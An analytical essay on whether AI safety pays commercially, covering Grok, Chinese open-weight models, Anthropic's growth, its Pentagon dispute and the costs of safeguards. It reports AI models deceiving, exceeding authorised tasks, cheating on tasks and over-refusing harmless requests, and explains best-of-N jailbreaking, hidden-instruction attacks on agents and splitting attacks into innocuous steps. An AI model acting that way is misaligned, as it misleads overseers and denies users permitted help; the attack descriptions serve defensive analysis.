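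Some of SpaceX's AI growth does not reflect demand for Grok. The company's AI revenue rose 247% in the second quarter of 2026, to $2.56 billion. Much of that came from renting computing power to rivals, including Anthropic, according to Lange (2026) in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*. Grok ranked fifth among seven assistants by web visits in May and was losing share. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding startup Cursor, which Musk hoped would help SpaceX catch up, according to Pearl (2026) in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. If Ramp counts Cursor's customers as SpaceXAI's, part of SpaceXAI's recent growth came from that purchase.

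Even so, the scandals did not stop businesses from adopting Grok. They may have slowed its growth, but we can't know how fast it would have grown without them. The scandals mostly harmed the women and children in the images, and a software company using Grok to write code could ignore that harm with little effect on its own business. The case therefore supports the view that buyers rarely pay to protect strangers, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would tolerate a model that leaked their own files.

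SpaceX included safety upgrades in Grok 4.7, a new model it launched in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Customers may have asked for the upgrades, but regulators had also asked for them.

### Cheap Chinese models

Businesses that use Chinese open-weight models may be accepting risks to themselves. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Complying with malicious requests mostly endangers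 other people, but an agent that obeys hidden instructions endangers the business using it. The US government has an interest in American models winning, and the gap may have changed since newer Chinese models came out.

According to Menlo, open-weight models grew from 11% to 19% of businesses' AI usage in a year but received only 4% of spending. Chinese models get 89% of that open-weight spending, or about 3.6% of all spending on models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) estimates that 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use open-weight models, far below those models' share of usage. Even 6.4% is probably too high, according to Ramp, because it counts customers of routing services, which also sell other models.

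The low price explains much of the appeal. Menlo's shares imply that the same usage costs less than a fifth as much on an open-weight model as on a closed one. Businesses can also reduce some of the risk themselves. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send its files to an outside provider, as it would with Claude or ChatGPT. If the model only sorts product reviews and can't send email or change files, hidden instructions can do little damage. Some of these customers may care about security and have decided that a cheap model is safe enough for a simple job.

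### Do regulated buyers behave differently?

Most of this evidence comes from consumers and from companies that adopt technology early, but banks, hospitals and power companies have more to lose. Gertz and Kilcrease expect these buyers to demand more safety than consumers do. If a model causes a power outage, the company that installed it may face lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity. The law can also make a business pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to protect them. Gertz and Kilcrease think demand from businesses could start a race to the top on safety if they become AI developers' most profitable customers, as people in the industry expect.

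The paper's case rests on these incentives and on dozens of interviews, and it is plausible for reliability and security. But cautious buyers, such as hospitals, can also protect themselves by not buying AI at all, in which case a safer supplier gains nothing. The paper cites government surveys in which only 18% of American businesses used AI for any purpose. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't estimate the risks, which gives nervous legal departments another reason to refuse it.

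Governments may have more reason than other customers to want safer models, since they answer for the safety of the whole population. Gertz and Kilcrease expect them to insist on reliability, especially in the armed forces, but also warn that they may press AI companies to loosen safeguards, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Grok's record did not stop the US government from working with xAI. Bode and Masnick, who write for Techdirt, quote a June 2026 Justice Department filing in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centre. The department opposed shutting off the centre's gas turbines because they powered AI work that "supports the Department of War's military operations".

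## Did safety cause Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic is the best reason to think safety can sell. Its founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, and by late 2026 it received more than half of what businesses spent on models through APIs. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) admits being slow to take it seriously as a business because it looked like a more cautious and less commercial OpenAI.

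But a company that prioritizes safety can grow for other reasons. Analysts, investors and critics have offered at least five explanations for Anthropic's growth, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Businesses trust Anthropic | Banks, hospitals and law firms adopt Claude first and stay when a rival's model is better |
| Its models are better at coding | Gains follow strong releases, are largest in coding and shrink when rivals catch up |
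| It concentrated on companies early | Most revenue comes from businesses, and others that did the same also do well |
| Its mission attracts researchers | Staff stay longer than at rivals, and its models improve faster |
| It got good publicity | Sudden gains follow news stories, mostly in the chat app, and may soon fade |

More than one of these explanations can be true. If Anthropic's safety mission attracts researchers who build better coding models, safety has helped the company even if its customers never think about it.

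### Which explanations fit the business figures?

The timing of Anthropic's growth most closely matches its release of better coding models. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many programmers preferred to OpenAI's models, in June 2024 and Claude Code in February 2025. Its share of API spending rose in both years. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled in the first two months of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms*.

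Anthropic's growth also slowed when its models disappointed people. Its revenue, calculated from Mowshowitz's figures, rose nearly 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. It rose only 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, as customers complained about several Claude models and OpenAI released a strong one. A reputation for safety can't easily explain this slowdown, especially as a court ruled in Anthropic's favour against the Pentagon that August.

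The argument that trust drove Anthropic's growth comes largely from people with something to sell. InterCapital asserts that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The claim about defence is odd, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The rest doesn't match payment or survey data well either. The heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers are mostly venture-backed technology firms, and a16z's survey of large companies showed OpenAI well ahead at the start of 2026.

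Most of the revenue also came from existing customers. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Since they already trusted Anthropic enough to buy from it, the increase is probably due more to coding agents, which send a model far more text than a person would type.

Trust may still help Anthropic keep customers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses data from the routing service OpenRouter, reports that 12.8% of accounts that started using Anthropic's models were still active in the twelfth week, the highest share for any company and twice Meta's 6.4%. But DeepSeek, whose models had done badly on the US government's safety tests, kept the most accounts for the first five weeks. These developers seem to have stayed with whatever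 worked for them.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on companies. That focus explains why most of its revenue comes from businesses, but not why those businesses preferred Claude. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has also focused on businesses for years and is still far smaller. Anthropic itself had only 12% of API spending in 2023. Its focus on companies probably helped it profit from coding models once it had strong ones.

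The evidence that the mission helps Anthropic keep its researchers is weaker. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Google DeepMind, which has no similar legal commitment to safety, kept 78%. People also stay at a successful company for the pay, interesting work and prospect of valuable shares, so high retention could be a result of Anthropic's growth as well as a cause.

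Market shares also can't separate coding quality from safety, since some customers may choose Claude Code partly because it reports failed tests honestly.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic's stance on safety became front-page news. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and until shortly before then it had been the only leading AI company approved to work on classified military systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person deciding to.

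On Tuesday, February 24, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to comply with his demands. According to *Anthropic has solved alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he threatened to either invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Dario Amodei refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes his argument that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run such weapons and would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He also told CBS News that crossing either line would go against American values.

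President Trump responded on Friday by calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordering every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Hours later OpenAI announced its own contract to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, said the contract included the same core limits: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. By Monday he had written that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then amended the contract, adding wording against the deliberate use of its models for domestic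 surveillance of Americans.

The contract itself was a small loss for Anthropic. The State of AI reports that in February the company was earning at a rate of $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million, paid in one year, would have been about 1.4% of the total. The designation was more dangerous because it could drive away other military contractors that used Claude. It stood for six months, until a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind it (The Information, *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

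### How large was the boycott?

Many of ChatGPT's users were angry about OpenAI's contract. Some posted guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude, and a Reddit post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, when the usual daily change was 9% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

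The same weekend, Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Its US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. On Monday, they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

The 295% increase compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's, so it can be large even when few users leave. If 1 in every 1,000 users deleted the app on an ordinary day, about 4 in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday. Sensor Tower did not publish the actual number.

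ChatGPT's number of active users fell much less. On Sunday its daily users in the United States were down 2% from the previous Monday, while visits to its American website were down 17%. Many people use ChatGPT for work, so some of that fall would have happened on any Sunday. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% on the Monday after the contract.

ChatGPT was also far larger to begin with. Sensor Tower put its mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* compares about 900 million ChatGPT users with 10 million people who used Claude on a typical day. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude and used it daily, Claude's daily users would have nearly doubled.

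ChatGPT soon regained first place in the App Store, according to 9to5Mac. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using the app each month by June. The boycott therefore affected Claude far more than ChatGPT.

### What else was helping Claude?

Claude had been climbing the App Store chart for a month before the dispute came to a head.

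| Date in 2026 | Claude's place in the US App Store | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 124th | Claude Code was growing quickly |
| February 8 | 42nd | Anthropic had just released Claude 4.6 and was advertising at the Super Bowl |
| Mid-February | Top 10 or top 20 | The advertisements were still getting attention |
| February 28 | 1st | Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, and OpenAI had accepted |

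The Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, an issue unrelated to preventing harm to strangers. Fast Company (2026) suggests that the advertisements may have started the surge, since Anthropic reported many more sign-ups after the game. Around the time of the dispute, Anthropic also gave free users a feature that let Claude remember their interests and projects between conversations.

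It isn't clear how much of the Super Bowl effect remained by late February. In EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson said Claude had been in the top 10 "nearly every single day" since February 8. But Sensor Tower ranked it more than 20 places below first on February 22. If Sensor Tower is right, the effect had partly worn off, and the dispute explains more of the final jump.

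Paid subscriptions had begun to rise even earlier. Card data from Consumer Edge show spending on Claude starting to rise around the end of 2025 (The New Consumer, 2026). Separate card data from Indagari show new subscriptions rising fastest from late January through February. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes this growth to new products and viral marketing as well as to the dispute, which was already in the news for part of that time.

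New models normally bring in customers without any help from politics. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that switching rises around major releases. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying it rises by about 25%, so a monthly share of 4% would become 5%.

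Claude's paying customers tripled between January and April, after the release of Claude 4.6. Growth after a release is usually much smaller, so either this model was unusually attractive or the advertisements, Claude Code and the dispute contributed a lot. Monthly data can't separate these possible causes because they all fell within a few weeks.

Google stayed out of the dispute, so Gemini's growth helps show how much of Anthropic's growth would have happened anyway. Gemini's American downloads rose by 9% that weekend, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. Evidently, not everyone who wanted to leave ChatGPT chose Anthropic, the company that had refused the Pentagon. ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Gemini's share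 rose from 14.7% to 25.1% over the same period, 9to5Mac reports.

### Did the new users stay?

Signal's surge in installs in 2021 was mostly over within three months, but Claude's surge lasted longer. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. They then held between 947 million and 969 million a month from May to August. (Visits are a steadier measure than installs, because one loyal user makes many visits but installs an app once.)

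Similarweb, which produced these estimates, also found that 45% of new users were still using the site six months after joining, up from 25%. Its data end in August, so the latest users it could have tracked for six months joined around the time of the dispute. But Claude's user retention was already improving. The share of its app's users who stopped using it fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, according to figures from the tracking firm Apptopia quoted by Digiday.

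Kitson reports that about 65% of Anthropic's new subscribers still pay after one month, 50% after three, 40% after six and 30% after a year, compared with about 45% of OpenAI's after a year. Egan and colleagues' data stop in April 2026, when nobody who joined because of the dispute had been a customer for more than about two months. The six-month and one-year figures therefore describe people who subscribed before it, for other reasons.

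Indagari's figures are harder to interpret. It found that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but estimated that Claude had only about 75% more paying consumers in June than in January. Some may have left, but The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes the increase as steady, so the two figures may count different things.

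Most people who were paying for ChatGPT before the dispute kept paying. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. People who already had Claude could leave ChatGPT more easily, but they made up only 6% of the group.

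None of this had much direct effect on Anthropic's income. About 2.9% of American consumers, or some 6 million people, paid for an AI service in April, and 0.5% paid for Claude (Faisal, 2026, *Only 2.9% of Americans Pay for AI*). If those roughly one million Claude subscribers each paid $30 a month, they would bring in about $370 million a year, less than 1% of the $47 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported that spring. Businesses could also have chosen Claude because of the dispute, perhaps at their employees' request, but nobody has published figures on how many did.

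### A safer model or a political stance?

Claude's new users were responding to Anthropic's conduct, or to OpenAI's, rather than to a safer model. Claude was as likely to invent an invoice number or leak a client list on the Saturday when it reached first place as it had been on the Thursday before.

OpenAI's conduct may have mattered more. Pulsar, which analyses public conversation, scored out of 100 how positively people talked about each company. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 after the dispute, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The fall in OpenAI's score accounts for about 70% of the increase in the gap between them.

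Party politics also played a part. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some people said they left ChatGPT because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a group supporting Trump. Trump's attack on Anthropic would have made Claude more appealing to his opponents, whatever they thought about autonomous weapons.

Altman's statement that OpenAI's contract contained the limits on military use did not calm the protest, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT were still increasing on Monday. This suggests that users cared about more than the limits. But they may not have believed Altman, and OpenAI's later amendment suggests that they had some reason for doubt.

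Anthropic changed its own safety policy in the same week, dropping a firm pledge to pause training if it could not guarantee that a more powerful model was safe. Digiday points out that the public responded to the visible fight rather than the details of the company's policy. Customers who were rewarding Anthropic for safety in general had reason to be disappointed, but probably few of them heard about the change.

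Still, some people changed products over harm that would mostly fall on others, which Grok's business customers had shown no sign of doing. This may be because switching was easier for ChatGPT users. They could install Claude for free in a minute and express an opinion by doing so, whereas a company that gave up Grok would have had to redo some of its work. Domestic surveillance could also affect ordinary Americans, so some of the new users may have been protecting themselves as well.

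### Thompson's argument and the charge of marketing

Safety could also help Anthropic through its effect on staff, even if customers ignored it. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Thompson (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government.

In this argument, Anthropic and OpenAI face an economic problem because they have spent heavily on models that competitors, mostly Chinese, then imitate and give away. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to other businesses, such as those that supply computing power or deal directly with users. A company in this position has good commercial reasons to limit what competitors can do with its best model. Thompson thinks Anthropic differs from other companies mainly in how it justifies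 such decisions.

A sincere belief in safety could make a company more ruthless, because engineers who would object to shutting out a rival for profit may work hard to do the same thing for safety. Reece (2026) quotes an example from Thompson's newsletter. In June, Thompson saw one of Anthropic's decisions about its Fable model as a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision" to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's employees and admirers saw a regrettable step that kept powerful AI in responsible hands.

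In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) applies the same reasoning to proposals for slowing the development of the strongest models. Thompson accepts that the proposals may be sincere but notes that a slowdown would also give the leading companies time to deal with the effects of their own rapid progress.

The argument is weak because it fits almost any decision. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Restrictions could keep dangerous models away from criminals, and they would also hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Someone who thinks the company is sincere and someone who thinks it is selfish would both have predicted that it wouldn't sign.

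Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. They think a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is really advertising how powerful the model is. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, then two months later it sold a version with more safeguards, called Fable. Thompson has some sympathy for these critics, but he found Fable very impressive and thinks the cautious release may have been justified.

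Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, blames Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. She told the Associated Press that Anthropic was "the No. 1 company to push ridiculous hype" about AI's abilities, and that this hype had encouraged the military to rely on systems that make too many mistakes. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, reposted a comment calling the company's troubles a "Hype Tax".

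Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press about Cummings's criticism, but it has answered the general charge elsewhere. Amodei told the public that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which plays down the technology's abilities rather than exaggerating them. The company's prospectus also describes its safety commitment as a risk as well as a selling point. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

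The refusal in February is better evidence. Digiday suggests that losing the contract may prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years, but Amodei couldn't have known that. The company faced a threat to its business with every military contractor, and the court ruling was still six months away. A firm that wanted only publicity could have found a safer way to get it.

### What evidence would separate these explanations?

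Researchers could test the value of trust by asking purchasing managers to choose between two models from samples of their work, first with the models' names hidden and then with them showing. If managers at banks and hospitals would pay more for Claude once they saw its name, its reputation would have value apart from its quality. Researchers could also vary what they tell managers about each company's safety record to find out whether safety accounts for that value.

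Anthropic could use its sales records to test whether trust helped it keep customers. If it did, Anthropic should have kept a larger share of its work from regulated firms than from software startups in the third quarter of 2026, when many customers preferred a rival's models. If both groups moved their work at the same rate, trust probably added little. The records would need to show which firms chose to stay and which were merely slow to switch.

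The card panels cover millions of people, so researchers could use them to help test the political explanation. They could compare new Claude subscriptions in Democratic and Republican areas after the dispute, using the weeks after the Super Bowl as a baseline. A jump only in Democratic areas would suggest that users were mostly reacting to Trump. Researchers could then follow subscribers from both periods for a year to see which group stayed longer.

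If researchers regularly turn down higher pay elsewhere to join Anthropic, and give safety as their reason before the company's shares have made them rich, the mission is attracting talent that money alone would not. Testing Thompson's argument would require looking at decisions in which safety and profit clearly conflict. A company that uses safety mainly to justify its business can be expected to weaken or drop a safeguard when it becomes expensive and nobody outside is watching.

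## What does safety cost the company that provides it?

Safety can cost an AI company money in four ways. Its model may be less capable. The model may refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. Its safeguards may need extra computing power or copies of customers' data. And while the company tests a finished model, customers have to wait or use another company's. Open disputes over safeguards are unusual, but in the summer of 2026, many of Anthropic's most cautious customers refused to accept one.

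### Lost capability

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer or better behaved. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an early case in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, and the model got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in greatly reduced the loss. People also preferred the new model's answers, so for most buyers it was the better product.

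More recent results also suggest that buyers give up little capability by choosing a more aligned model. Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Mythos 5.1 was both more capable than Mythos 5 and less likely to cheat on tasks or ignore explicit limits. These are Anthropic's own tests, but the combination makes sense, because a coding agent that deletes failing tests is both less useful and less aligned.

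Preventing misuse reduces performance more. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, so the stricter safeguards kept the model from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. A customer who never works on security would probably see a smaller drop, and a firm that tests clients' defences would see a larger one.

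The loss would have been larger if Fable had refused outright. When its safeguards stopped it during a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over, so a false alarm gave the customer a weaker answer instead of none.

### False alarms and extra computing

AI companies often use classifiers to detect misuse. These are separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Adding the classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of real users' requests. For a service with a million requests a day, that would mean about 3,800 more refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

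Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a cheaper system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A quick check screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a slower, more careful classifier. This takes about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of real requests. Engineers had removed most of the cost of this safeguard in about a year.

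Fable 5's safeguards covered more subjects and at first stopped many harmless requests. By September, Anthropic had made them 85% less likely to stop harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

Anthropic also expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards, partly because it had relaxed a rule. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search software for security flaws, which the earlier safeguards prevented, but it is still not allowed to write programs that exploit them. A fall in false alarms can therefore mean that a safeguard has become more accurate, more permissive, or both.

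### Why Anthropic wanted to keep customers' requests

Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept no copy of their requests or Claude's answers. From June 9, 2026, even businesses with these agreements had to let Anthropic store everything they sent and received for 30 days if they used its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same requirement applied to all other users of those models.

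According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 versions give the attacker a 95% chance of success. A classifier that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect the series.

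A hacker can also divide a break-in into steps that look like ordinary work, such as listing the computers on a network, testing a password and copying a folder. Some criminals use stolen passwords to get into a legitimate business's account, and an AI company may catch them only because the account's activity changes.

Anthropic limited its own access to the stored text. A few approved employees could read a conversation if the system flagged it for possible serious harm or the customer asked in writing. They couldn't copy it, and the system recorded each time they looked. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless an investigation or the law required keeping it longer. It also promised not to train its models on the text.

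Many customers objected to the data retention requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that using the models cancelled any zero-retention agreement for that work, with no way to opt out. Privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

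Some customers worried more about what AI companies might learn from stored data than about the storage itself. In July Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned businesses that they give up their knowledge as well as their money when they buy AI. Nadella was not a neutral adviser, since Microsoft sells its own AI products, but several large companies had similar fears. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes firms that limited which models their staff could use and for which tasks. Anthropic's promise not to train on customers' data didn't end these worries, because customers had no easy way to check it.

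### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed the design

On August 19, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system keeps a customer's requests on computers the customer controls, where automated software looks for patterns across the requests. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

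If the system finds a likely attack, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't see the text. It can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and can send OpenAI evidence to appeal. As the law requires, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that only early customers were testing the system.

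In its instructions for developers, OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention. A bank that chose OpenAI for zero retention could therefore face the same problem with a later model.

The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company was working on a similar system with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack. Anthropic could hardly have consulted that many customers overnight, so OpenAI's announcement probably affected when Anthropic announced its system more than how it designed it.

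Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can keep the logs in their existing cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of stolen passwords, serious cyberattacks or attempts to develop biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, regulated firms wanted their own staff to review these warnings because rules restrict who may see documents such as privileged legal advice or reports on a drug's safety.

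| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's system | Anthropic's new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud supplier | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who reviews a warning | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI sees its type and severity | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated monitoring |

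All three designs can detect a thief who uses one bank's account to prepare an attack over several days. They differ more when the thief has stolen passwords from ten companies and splits the work evenly among their accounts. Logs held in one place could reveal the whole attack, but if each company keeps its own logs, each sees only a fragment. OpenAI might notice ten similar warnings at once, but only if each fragment looked suspicious enough to trigger one.

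Sending warnings to the customer also works best when the customer is the victim. If a company's own managers are misusing the model, they are unlikely to report themselves. Anthropic offers the new system only to eligible businesses, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. Yet in the same announcement it argued that checking requests separately and discarding them was "not sufficient" to catch the most sophisticated misuse. For almost three months, it accepted weaker protection for the public so that it could serve customers who had rejected stronger protection. A company that cared only about sales might have done the same, but it would have had less reason to build the new system.

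*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep the text on their own servers. Anthropic says the change is arriving in phases, so some customers may have had to wait longer.

### Did the June rule drive customers away?

Businesses bought surprisingly little of Fable 5 in July, its first full month. It accounted for 6% of the text that Ramp's customers exchanged with Anthropic's models and 11.4% of their spending on those models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. These shares imply that Fable cost about twice as much as the other Claude models they used for the same amount of text. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, accounted for 25% of the text they exchanged with OpenAI's models and 23% of their spending on those models. Ramp's customers spent about three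 quarters as much on Fable as on Sol.

Ramp's report blames the price, since Fable cost twice as much as Sol and many customers found Sol good enough. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, later blamed both the cost and the data storage rule, according to Kitson. Anthropic also took Fable and Mythos offline on June 12 because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, Fortune (2026) reported that week. Service resumed on July 1, but the price changed several times that month, according to 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026).

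Comparing businesses with and without zero-retention agreements would help separate the effect of price from that of privacy. The June rule didn't change storage terms for businesses without an agreement, so if they also avoided Fable, the rule can't be the reason. Ramp hasn't made this comparison, but many of its customers are small technology firms, which are less likely than banks to have these agreements. Price therefore probably explains most of the weak demand in Ramp's figures.

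Later spending also suggests that price mattered. Ramp reports that the average price its customers paid for the same amount of text fell by 41% between March and early September, and that some companies made cheaper models the default for all their staff. These companies were avoiding OpenAI's most expensive models as well as Anthropic's.

Retention probably mattered much more to large regulated companies, many of which are missing from Ramp's figures. Anthropic consulted a quarter of America's 100 largest companies and all of the country's biggest banks about the new system. It probably would not have done so if complaints about retention had cost it nothing.

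In September, Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 with zero retention, fewer false alarms and a price cut of about 25% for typical work. Because it made these changes together, any increase in demand could have come from any of them or from the better model.

The rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales of Fable without driving away many customers. A bank that rejected the storage terms could keep its old agreement and use Claude Opus, which the rule didn't cover. Anthropic would then lose only the difference between the two models' prices. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison, although growth was slower over the third quarter as a whole.

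### What did the delayed releases cost?

In April, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with only a few dozen American companies because the model could find security holes that experts had missed for decades, Anthropic's Guillaume Princen told AFP in an interview carried by TechCentral.ie (2026). Everyone else had to wait about two months for Fable 5, which came out in June.

Anthropic didn't visibly lose customers during the wait. In April it passed OpenAI in adoption among Ramp's businesses for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with Ramp's later ones, because Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a new method in June. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but customers were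 willing to buy its other models.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company might not have been able to sell Mythos widely in April. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the computing power to serve so large a model to everyone. Anthropic also benefited from the model before releasing it. In a report on the model's risks, the company says its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and producing data.

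OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it failed internal tests of the company's alignment standards, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests reportedly found more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Both faults could have harmed the model's buyers, whereas Mythos Preview's hacking ability mostly threatened other people.

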